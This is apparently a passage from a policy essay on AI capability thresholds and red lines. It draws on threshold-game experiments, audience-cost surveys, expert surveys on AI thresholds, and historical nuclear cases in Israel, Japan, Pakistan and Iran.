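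These players knew how likely each possible threshold was, but nobody knows this for AI. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports a related experiment in which some players did not know these odds. Uncertainty was particularly harmful in their groups. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to pay and to share the burden fairly.

But players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to a review of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They still don't usually cooperate enough to avoid the loss.

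### Whether pledges help

Non-binding pledges can help a group reach a shared target. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave players unequal amounts of money and had them contribute over several rounds towards a fixed target. A group that missed the target had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything its members had left. Inequality made success less likely, while communication through these pledges made it much more likely. In the groups that succeeded, richer players tended to signal early that they would pay more, and the gap between rich and poor closed as the game went on.

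The threshold in that game was known, but some players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment knew only the range it fell in. As the range widened, the average pledge rose from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average payment fell by half. With the widest range, fewer than one in five players paid what they had promised. Players who knew the threshold mostly used their pledges to tell the others what they would do, while players facing a wide range mostly used them to get the others to pay.

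Communication also seems to work better on some people than on others. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which groups did better when players told each other how they felt about the group's prospects, because cooperative players kept cooperating after the group had fallen behind. It made no difference to players determined to free-ride.

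A non-binding statement about AI is therefore most useful between parties that would each want to keep to a limit if the other did. If one party would rather cross the limit whatever the other does, a generous promise may be a warning sign, because promises were most generous in the version of the game where players were least likely to keep them.

### How far the game resembles AI

Of these results, the individual calculation applies most readily to AI. A developer will hold back out of self-interest only if it believes its own next step makes a real difference to the danger. If the danger could begin anywhere over many generations of models, one more training run looks nearly harmless, and every developer can reason this way at the same time.

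In the game, the threshold was the point at which the loss occurred. In AI, "threshold" can mean either the point where danger begins or the point specified in a rule. OpenAI's Critical level is the company's judgement about where a certain kind of danger begins, and it may be wrong. More exact wording would make the rule clearer without reducing uncertainty about where the danger begins. The laboratory results concern uncertainty about the danger, so they do not show that a precisely worded rule would produce the cooperation seen at 150 chips.

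Enforcement could make the two more alike. If a government reliably punished any developer that crossed a written limit, developers would face a loss at a known point even though the underlying danger remained uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a similar approach to climate change, citing the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that used trade restrictions to make countries comply. They also doubt that better warning of a tipping point would be enough, because warnings can be wrong and tend to come late.

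In other respects AI is a harder problem than the game. All ten players had the same money and faced the same loss, and nobody could profit from the disaster. An AI developer may profit a great deal from being first to cross a threshold, while much of the harm falls on other people. In the game, a generous player could also make up for a selfish one, but if one developer trains a model that crosses a threshold, the other developers' restraint cannot undo it.

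The players also could not lie about what they had paid, because the computer showed everyone's contributions after each decision was in. An AI company, by contrast, generally knows far more than its rivals about what its models can do. But the players had no later rounds in which to punish a cheat, and such rounds sustain cooperation in repeated games. Eight groups in ten succeeded anyway. Governments and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they are better placed than the students were to punish cheating.

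Another type of experiment resembles AI more closely because it asks people to hold back instead of paying in. Players take what they like from a common stock of uncertain size and get nothing if together they take too much. *On the Provision of Public Goods* notes that the less certain players are about the size of the stock, the more they tend to overestimate it and the more they take. Researchers have suggested optimism and self-interest among the reasons. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's own review, the effect is clear only when the uncertainty is very large. But an AI company interpreting its own loosely worded threshold has much more money at stake than these players did.

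### Whether the public punishes a broken commitment

A leader who breaks a commitment may lose public support, and this risk could make governments keep to a limit even if no court would enforce it. Political scientists call this loss of support an audience cost. They measure it as the difference in approval between a leader who makes a threat and then backs down and one who stays out of the dispute.

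Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, tested whether a threat's wording affects how much approval a president loses by abandoning it. In two large survey experiments, they measured approval of an American president after every possible ending to a crisis, including a foreign concession, a retreat and a lost war. Presidents lost less approval for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one. As an example, the researchers compare George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with John F. Kennedy's more specific announcement that American forces would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Bush's wording would have let him accept several outcomes and still claim to have kept his word.

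Retreating could also hurt a president's approval more than fighting a war he was going to lose. This makes a specific threat more believable, but it is also a reason to be careful about making one.

A later survey experiment tested the same idea with nuclear threats. The researchers had 1,001 American adults read about a fictional President Smith, who learns that North Korea is preparing a chemical attack. In some versions of the story, Smith only announced the news. In others, he promised an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, or said outright that he would use nuclear weapons. In the story, North Korea then attacked Okinawa and killed about 2,000 people.

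When Smith responded with conventional weapons, respondents who had read the vague threat approved of him about as much as those who had read no threat, while those who had read the explicit nuclear threat approved clearly less. In a follow-up test, respondents thought nuclear use about equally likely after either threat. They seem to have understood what Smith was suggesting with the vague threat without treating it as a promise. He therefore lost little approval by not following through on it, which also gives an adversary a reason to discount such a threat.

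Making a statement public may matter less than making it exact. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, an experiment with 1,203 US citizens, found that both public and private threats made people expect a country to stand firm, and that public threats did so only slightly more.

These experiments may make audience costs look more important than they are, because respondents are told exactly what a leader promised and then asked to judge him on it. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that audience costs are fairly rare in real crises. The public cares about the country's reputation and honour, largely regardless of whether the leader has made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that receive democratic threats also don't see them the way the theory assumes.

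An AI company's threshold is a promise to hold back rather than a threat to act. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues point out that if people dislike inconsistency for its own sake, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. A company that promises to pause and then carries on is more like this leader than like one who backs down from a threat. But voters are likely to hear about a war, whereas few customers read a safety framework. Regulators, journalists and the company's own staff are the most likely to notice a broken threshold, and none of these experiments tested how they would react.

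### What people who work on AI think of red lines

Surveys of AI experts can show what kinds of threshold they would support and what problems they expect, but not whether a threshold would hold, since respondents are mostly judging rules that nobody has yet tried to enforce.

The largest survey on the subject is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 answered at least part of the questionnaire between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). A parallel public consultation began in late July.

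| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Companies should pause if they cross a red line | 1.27 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Companies should pause if they pass a capability threshold and lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
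| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed most with the survey's statement about outside verification and least with its statement that companies should set thresholds by themselves. They were much less sure that a threshold needs a number. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed, a larger share than for any other statement. They also worried that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, which is some reason to hesitate over using numbers.

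The strong support for pausing at a red line is less informative than it looks because Schuett and colleagues defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Respondents who accepted that definition had already accepted most of the case for companies to stop there. The researchers also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

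Private-sector respondents were less worried than other respondents about the limits of current tests. They were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, rating that idea 0.5 on average, compared with 1.33 among the others.

A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked more directly whether red lines were worth having. They focused on the danger of AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most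 severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

The researchers who supported red lines saw many of the same problems as those who opposed them, including how to specify the line. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to capture. More abstract wording, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure.

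Verification and enforcement were another problem. A researcher at a leading AI company called getting people to verify compliance "a nightmare". Some interviewees thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. Outsiders might not know that there was anything to check, because companies might keep models that can do AI research for their own use, as half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected.

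They also worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be worthless. One interviewee at a leading company expected that a threshold chosen now would look silly in hindsight, because models might pass it without much happening. A former employee of a leading company was more sympathetic and described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

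These views come from a small group that does not represent AI researchers as a whole. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations, and one researcher working alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews. Field and colleagues also used Anthropic's model Claude to classify interviewees' positions on some questions, including red lines. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons AI researchers give than of how many hold each view.

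Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. With reporting, governments don't have to guess today which capability will matter in three years. But a government that receives the reports still has to decide when to step in, and if it has set no threshold beforehand, it will have to do so while the company is already moving ahead.

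## Unwritten tolerance of nuclear capability in Israel and Japan

### Why a state may stop short of a bomb

The latent capability to build nuclear weapons is usually called nuclear latency. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a report on a 2014 workshop in Washington, defines it to include expertise and materials as well as machinery. Researchers who count latent states usually apply a narrower test of whether a state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), a talk on his book of the same name, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls making enriched uranium or plutonium by far the hardest step towards a bomb. The state must then build the weapon and fit it to a missile or another means of delivery.

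The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most states to make nuclear weapons but allows them to become latent, meaning able to make them. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, argue that this makes latency attractive to a government that is unsure whether it will ever want a bomb, because it can prepare for one legally and avoid the worst of the sanctions, sabotage and military threats that a secret weapons programme invites. They count 32 states that have been latent at some time. Ten of these went on to build nuclear weapons, 17 others had a weapons programme at some point, and five never had one. Rivalries, alliances and economic capacity explained which states became latent, while energy needs generally did not.

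Latency may also give a state some of the benefits of a bomb. Fuhrmann's book chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways it could do so. A state can threaten to build a weapon if others challenge it, threaten to build one during a war and then use it, or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has one. In 1977, for example, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

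Such a threat only works if it comes with a believable promise of restraint, because a rival that doubts the promise has a reason to attack early. Yugoslavia's rivals had to believe that it would build a bomb if they attacked and would not build one if they left it alone.

Israel is a different case because it probably has nuclear weapons and declines to say so, a policy scholars call opacity. Fuhrmann does not count Israel as latent after 1967, when it is widely believed to have assembled its first bomb. Israel had good reasons to keep quiet. President Nasser of Egypt had said in 1961 that his country would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The US State Department expected most of the world to blame the United States if Israel became known as a nuclear power.

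### A pledge with two meanings

Israel began building its nuclear site at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. American officials worked out its purpose in December 1960, and the Kennedy and Johnson administrations arranged for experts to visit it every year. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), a history based on declassified American documents, reports that the Israelis hid their work well and had reached the threshold of a bomb by late 1966. Meanwhile, Israel repeatedly promised not to be "the first power in the Middle East to introduce nuclear weapons".

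In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to establish what "introduce" meant. He was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington. Warnke said that a country introduced nuclear weapons when it possessed all the physical parts of one. Rabin replied that the country had to have tested its weapons and publicly declared them. Warnke later told Cohen that this answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

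Cohen and Burr (2006) wrote that, in Rabin's reading, introducing nuclear weapons required both a test and a declaration. But in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, an introduction to a later release of documents, Burr and Cohen (2014) wrote that he said either a test or an official acknowledgement would be enough. If both were required, Israel could have carried out a secret test without breaking its pledge.

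President Johnson told Warnke not to press the point. The two governments completed the sale with an exchange of letters in which each kept its own interpretation of "introduction". The pledge was in writing, but both sides knew they disagreed about what it prohibited.

### The argument in Washington

Within a month of Richard Nixon becoming president in January 1969, Warnke urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a serious effort to stop Israel's work on nuclear weapons and strategic missiles. Laird agreed. Joseph Sisco, the State Department official responsible for the Middle East, was just as worried about the program. He thought Israel might keep all the parts of a weapon ready and leave only final assembly and testing for later. But he doubted that the United States could do much, because serious pressure would have to be public and would cause an extraordinary political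 row at home, while half-measures such as withholding arms would probably fail.

In April the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a secret study of the options. The State Department and the Pentagon agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons, but the State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted to make firm demands from the start.

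Even the officials who favoured pressure were prepared to accept much of Israel's nuclear work. David Packard, Laird's deputy, told a meeting on 26 June that the United States "could live with a secret research and development program" if Israel signed the treaty and gave assurances that it would not deploy weapons. A paper drafted for Nixon a few days later dismissed getting Israel to abandon its programme as unrealistic and proposed trying to stop it from assembling complete devices. This was a much weaker aim, and American officials would have struggled to verify compliance because a state can assemble a weapon quickly and indoors.

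Packard still thought the United States had to use its leverage. In a memo to Laird on 14 July, he wrote that failing to do so "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel" and leave Israel in control of matters dangerous to American security. Kissinger was moving towards a different view. In a draft memo to Nixon from about 19 July, he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He suggested that the real American aim might be to keep an Israeli bomb from becoming "an established international fact". Historians do not know whether Nixon received the memo.

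By mid-July, Nixon was reluctant to use the Phantoms as leverage. So when Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, met Rabin on 29 July, they could ask for assurances but had little to threaten him with. Rabin gave them no answers, and eventually suggested leaving the matter to his prime minister, Golda Meir, who was due in Washington in September.

### The meeting nobody recorded

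Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. Burr and Cohen report that neither country's national archives appear to hold any record of what they agreed. Nixon told the American ambassador to Israel that he had dictated a record, but nobody has found it. The ambassador and Sisco tried for months afterwards to obtain it. Kissinger wrote "have never seen" at the top of a memo about their request.

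Historians have had to infer the terms from what the two governments wrote and did later. The best clue is in Kissinger's reports to Nixon that autumn. Kissinger wrote that Nixon had told Meir his primary concern was that Israel should make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and should not begin a test programme. This evidence is second-hand, because Kissinger had not been in the room, but Nixon had been and could have corrected him. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of documents from this debate, sums up Meir's apparent promise as no test, no declaration and no visibility.

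Shortly after the meeting, Rabin answered the questions that Richardson had asked in July.

| What Richardson asked for in July 1969 | What Rabin answered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| An assurance that "non-introduction" meant not possessing nuclear weapons | Israel "will not become a nuclear power" | Washington accepted the wording, which left possession open |
| Israel's signature on the NPT | The new government would consider it | In February 1970 Rabin said that Israel had no intention of signing |
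| No production or deployment of Jericho missiles for three years | No deployment until at least 1972 | Washington accepted this if Israel agreed to further talks; the answer did not cover production |

Kissinger asked Rabin how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording. Kissinger nevertheless advised Nixon to accept Israel's wording, because it resembled the promise that non-nuclear states make in the NPT. It would also give the administration, on its internal record, "a rationale for standing down". The vague wording let Kissinger end the argument within his own government without settling it with Israel.

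### What followed

The American visits to Dimona ended. They had never been thorough. The team that went in July 1969 could not make a full examination, and its members thought Washington was unwilling to back a real inspection in which they could ask pertinent questions. Still, the visits had given the United States a regular look inside the site, and Rabin had cited them as evidence that the existing arrangement was working.

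The White House ended the visits without telling the lower-level officials who handled them. In June 1970 an official on the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one. Harold Saunders, who worked for Kissinger, had already pointed out that it would help to tell the three or four people most responsible for carrying out the president's policy what it was. Unwritten understandings between leaders are easy to keep from the public, but the officials who have to apply them may not know about them either.

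In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's nuclear programme. The CIA was prepared to say that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. State Department officials wanted a much less definite answer, partly because a firm statement might leak and "would have the effect of fact". According to Cohen and Burr, the department refused to endorse the CIA's estimate even in a classified hearing. By then the understanding, which had begun as a restraint on Israel, also limited what American officials would tell Congress.

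Israel has kept closely to its side of the arrangement. It made no public display of its nuclear capability even in the worst days of the 1973 war, after Egypt and Syria attacked it. One possible exception is a double flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in September 1979. Some researchers believe it was a secret Israeli test, but a White House panel thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Neither the Israeli nor the American government has changed its position because of it.

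In 2014, 45 years after the meeting, Cohen and Burr wrote in *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* that the understanding was still the basis of nuclear relations between the two countries, although neither had ever confirmed it. By then the arsenal was widely known. Unofficial estimates put it at about 80 warheads, and Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, had given photographs of the site to a British newspaper in 1986. The arrangement survived because it depended on what the two governments said, and neither treated Vanunu's disclosure as an Israeli declaration.

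### A compromise or a concession

One advantage of the understanding was that it set a limit both governments could easily observe. Israel's rivals and allies would probably notice a test and could not miss a declaration, whereas possession was very hard to check. A test is also the kind of clear break that Schelling thought suited unspoken limits, while a bomb programme advances gradually. Both countries had strong reasons to keep quiet, so neither had much to gain from breaking the agreement. Kissinger believed that a secret programme would not disturb the region the way an open one would. By September 1969 it may also have been too late to stop Israel from getting a bomb. The State Department's briefing for Nixon said that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb".

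A less flattering reading is that the United States gave up its limit and kept the word "introduction" for the weaker terms it accepted. American negotiators had wanted Israel to promise not to possess nuclear weapons, sign the NPT and limit its missiles. They got a delay in missile deployment and a definition of "introduction" close to the one Rabin had offered ten months earlier, and they lost their access to Dimona. Nixon had ruled out using the Phantoms as leverage before Richardson questioned Rabin, so nobody knows whether pressure would have worked. Cohen and Burr add that the arrangement opens the United States to charges of a nuclear double standard, and that governments cannot properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East unless Israel's arsenal is openly acknowledged.

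On capability, the documents better support the second reading. The understanding did not require Israel to stop at any particular number or type of weapon, and it gave the United States no means of checking. But it did restrain Israel's behaviour. Forgoing tests presumably left Israel less certain that its weapons would work, and staying silent meant it could not openly threaten to use them.

The effect of Israel's opacity on other countries is harder to judge. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, and it may have found this easier because Israel had not declared that it had nuclear weapons. But opacity did not stop Iraq from trying to build a bomb in the 1980s.

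Under a similar understanding about AI, a rival might be free to train a dangerous model but not to release or demonstrate it. Such a limit would be easy to observe, but it would do little to reduce the risk that the rival uses the model in secret or that someone steals it.

### Japan's inspected capability

Japan is latent in the strict sense. It has ratified the NPT, opens its nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and has no known nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann cites a 1999 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could build a crude device within a year. Some analysts think two years is more realistic, while others think it would take less than six months.

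Japan's capability comes from its civilian nuclear industry, which reprocesses used fuel so that reactors can burn the plutonium. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government body, the country owned about 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2023. About 8.6 tonnes were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone could in principle supply about a thousand bombs. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to work with than the kind that weapons states prefer, but a skilled designer could make a bomb from it.

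The United States gave Japan written advance consent to reprocess fuel of American origin in a 1988 cooperation agreement. The agreement's initial term ended in 2018, and it has continued since, although either government can end it with six months' notice. Also in 2018, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that the country's plutonium stockpile would shrink and would not exceed its level at the time, about 47 tonnes.

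How close Japan may come to a bomb is unwritten. The cooperation agreement does not require Japan to stay a minimum number of months away from building one, and a large plutonium stockpile does not violate the NPT if it is under inspection. Other governments tolerate the stockpile mainly because they believe Japan does not intend to build weapons. Whitlark and Mehta find that the United States tends to cooperate more with latent states whose programmes are in the open, and cite Japan after 1972 as an example.

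Some Japanese officials have nevertheless seen a military use for the capability. Fuhrmann quotes one former defence minister who said it had "very great defensive deterrent functions", and another who called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. An unnamed defence ministry official said that Japan would probably begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even without a nuclear warhead. Japan can benefit from this possibility even if its government never threatens to build the weapons.

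Inspections give other governments a good chance of noticing if Japan diverts nuclear material, perhaps early enough to respond, though inspectors cannot know what a future Japanese government would decide. The United States gave up even the limited access it had in Israel, so it had to rely on intelligence and trust.

Part of Japan's arrangement would be hard to reproduce for AI. Inspectors can measure plutonium and tell when some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the copy.

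### Whether latency deters or provokes

Political scientists have also tried to measure what latency does for the states that have it. Much of this work relies on a dataset by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach. *nl_1.2_df*, a version published for other researchers, has 253 entries covering known enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. In his book, Fuhrmann identifies 33 countries with such plants. Lodgaard writes in a short review that thirteen of them could make only laboratory quantities of bomb material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten became nuclear-armed.

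In one test, Fuhrmann used votes at the United Nations to measure how similar the foreign policies of rival states were between 1946 and 2010. He compared the change after one rival became latent with the change in otherwise similar pairs. If the latent state did not appear to be racing for a bomb, the rivals' policies became 8 to 12 per cent more alike for at least six years. If it was racing for one, they became 10 to 32 per cent less alike. Restrained latent states also faced fewer international crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. States that were racing for a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

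Mehta and Whitlark reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, which examined military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The studies may disagree partly because they compare different things. An average across all latent states could hide a benefit for cautious states if those racing for a bomb do badly. But Fuhrmann acknowledges that his division has a weakness. Deterrence depends on what rivals believe about a programme, while his statistics record what the latent state was doing. Even officials within one country disagree about another's intentions, as Israeli officials have about Iran's.

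Latency can also help a state bargain. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, finds that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons, while many others tried and failed. In an earlier article, summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that there is a "sweet spot" between too little capability and too much. A state far from a bomb cannot make a frightening threat, while a state very close to one has trouble convincing anyone that it will stop if it gets what it wants.

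These findings rest on a small number of countries, and the dataset may miss plants that governments hid. Many of the latent states were American allies, so it is hard to separate the effect of latency from that of American protection. Votes at the United Nations are an indirect sign of whether one state has deterred another. Because Fuhrmann excludes Israel after 1967, his results are more relevant to arrangements like Japan's than to opacity.

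Latency is least useful in a short war. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to build a bomb by April 1991. American commanders worried that he might already have one, but they attacked anyway, and Iraq had lost the war by the end of February.

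## Numerical limits on enrichment in Pakistan and Iran

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges, which force more of the heavier isotope outwards. Each centrifuge separates very little, so the plant passes the gas through long chains of them. The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium-235 in the resulting uranium. Inspectors can measure it by sampling the gas or wiping surfaces for stray particles, and they can weigh the cylinders that hold the uranium to find out how much there is. No dangerous AI capability has a measure as well defined as the enrichment level.

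The enrichment scale is easy to misread because a plant that has reached 20 per cent has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent usual for weapons. A percentage also doesn't show how much uranium a state has or how fast it could enrich more. These gaps caused a lot of trouble in Iran's case. In Pakistan's case, American officials knew the country had passed the limit and had to decide whether to respond.

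### The limit Reagan set for Pakistan

President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 under the Symington Amendment, after his administration discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the channel for American aid to the mujahidin, the Afghan fighters resisting the invasion. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), the Reagan administration worked with Congress to waive the amendment for five years.

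Reagan had his own conditions, which he gave in person to Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, in December 1982. American officials gave them to Pakistan's foreign minister in an informal diplomatic paper in May 1984. According to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency memo by Kenneth Adelman, the United States would have to end security assistance if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, transferred the technology for one, violated international safeguards, or reprocessed reactor fuel without safeguards.

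The list left out enrichment, so Pakistan could have stockpiled bomb-grade uranium without breaking any of the conditions. By the summer of 1984, intelligence reports suggested that it would soon be able to do so. Zia had told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich above 5 per cent, a level suited to power reactors. Officials in Washington wanted Zia to put this in writing.

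Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, a collection of declassified documents, shows that the Pentagon preferred to warn Zia of the "gravest impact" if he broke his word, while Adelman's agency wanted an explicit threat to end aid. On 4 September Adelman told Reagan that less precise language might lead Zia to expect aid even if he began to stockpile nuclear weapons. Adelman thought Zia would be wrong to expect this, because Congress would overwhelmingly vote to stop the money.

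In his letter of 12 September, Reagan thanked Zia for the assurance and wrote that enrichment above 5 per cent would have the same significance, and the same implications for the security relationship, as the acts the two men had discussed in 1982. Neither the letter nor the talking points drafted for Hinton to use when he delivered it mentioned ending aid, though Zia could work out that penalty by comparing the letter with the paper from May. This vagueness left Reagan free not to act if Pakistan exceeded the limit.

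Zia replied on 7 November that Pakistan had no intention of making or exploding a nuclear device and would not produce weapons-grade uranium. He also promised to do nothing to embarrass Reagan's administration. He did not mention the 5 per cent limit, and he wrote that he had "some misgivings about the value of unilateral gestures" when India had rejected mutual inspections.

Reagan's staff found the letter disappointing and wanted to press for limits they could verify. But a National Security Council memo and the deputy national security adviser's handwritten note on it both gave the limit as 3 per cent. Officials had kept the number secret, although the letter leaked to the press that October. Some of the people responsible for the limit could not remember it. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

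### A violation that everyone knew about

In June 1986, Adelman wrote that Pakistan had broken the pledge and produced enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb. He also wrote that Zia had lied to American officials when they confronted him with the evidence in April. Adelman wanted Reagan to tell Pakistan's prime minister, who was about to visit Washington, that military sales would stop while the administration reviewed its policy. He was confident that Zia would give way, partly because Pakistan already had some bomb-grade uranium and so had less need to make more.

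Adelman admitted that the plan could backfire. He assumed that nobody wanted to end aid and damage the war effort in Afghanistan, so Reagan might have to reverse himself if Zia refused. Adelman even accepted that the "least bad alternative" might eventually be to tolerate Pakistani enrichment. The threat was weak because Zia could see how much the Americans needed him, and even Adelman, the most determined advocate of enforcement in Washington, did not want to carry out the full penalty.

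The case against enforcement was also stronger than it may look now. In 1985 the CIA predicted that if Washington cut off aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up work on the bomb. In December 1987 Reagan similarly told Congress that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring nuclear explosives. Nobody can test that claim directly, but Pakistan had kept enriching uranium while it received aid.

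In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that American information pointed to enrichment above 90 per cent at Kahuta. Zia laughed off the charge and said that the United States would have to accept his word. Pakistani officials had already refused independent verification as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Inspectors could have settled the matter, but American officials knew what was happening without them.

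In the simple repeated game, a detected violation ends the agreement. The United States detected Pakistan's violation but kept cooperating because it would otherwise have lost its route into Afghanistan, so better monitoring would not have helped much.

A looser, unwritten limit seems to have replaced the numerical one. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, State Department officials wrote in spring 1987 that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President." Zia had offered this pledge in 1984 in place of the 5 per cent limit. Like the American understanding with Israel, it concerned what Pakistan did openly. Senator John Glenn drew the same comparison in November 1984, telling Pakistani officials that they were developing weapons but stopping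 short of a test, as Israel had.

### What the Pressler Amendment changed

In 1985 Congress passed the Solarz Amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to a country that illegally tried to buy in the United States material for nuclear weapons. Congress also passed the Pressler Amendment that year, which applied only to Pakistan and prohibited aid unless the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one.

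The Solarz law was tested in July 1987, when US agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. A jury convicted him that December. In January 1988, Reagan invoked the law and then waived it in the interest of national security, as its text allowed. Representative James Leach had said at a hearing that a waiver was "virtually inevitable" because the law put so much pressure on the administration.

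The Pressler Amendment gave the president no such waiver. Under Reagan's letter, aid continued until he decided to stop it, but under the statute, aid stopped unless the president signed a statement to Congress, which anyone could read. He could therefore no longer put off the decision indefinitely.

But the statute's limit was looser than the letter's, because Pakistan could enrich to 90 per cent without possessing a device. The administration had defined possession to include having all the parts needed to assemble a bomb quickly, and in 1986 Adelman did not see how his agency could convincingly support another certification. Reagan continued to certify, including in December 1987, four months after Armacost confronted Zia about Kahuta.

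The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified again that October but not in October 1990, and the aid stopped. Norman Wulf, Adelman's acting successor, had warned in December 1987 that the relationship was unlikely to survive the end of the Afghan war without real nuclear restraint from Pakistan.

American officials had become more worried about Pakistan's programme by 1990, so the end of the war may not be the whole explanation. Still, they had known about the bomb-grade uranium for at least four years. The statute did not force Reagan to act while he needed Pakistan, and it had its main effect after that need had passed, when Bush would have had to sign a doubtful statement to keep the aid going. By then it was too late to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, and the country tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

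The problem of needing the violator could also arise with AI. A government that relied on one company's AI models to defend its networks would find it hard to punish that company for crossing a threshold, however precisely it had worded the threshold.

### Netanyahu's line

Iran's first centrifuges followed designs from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had founded the plant at Kahuta. By 2012 Iran was enriching uranium to 20 per cent, officially as fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. At the UN General Assembly that September, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line near the top. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium to move quickly to a weapon. He gave no amount, but analysts took him to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, enough for one bomb if enriched further.

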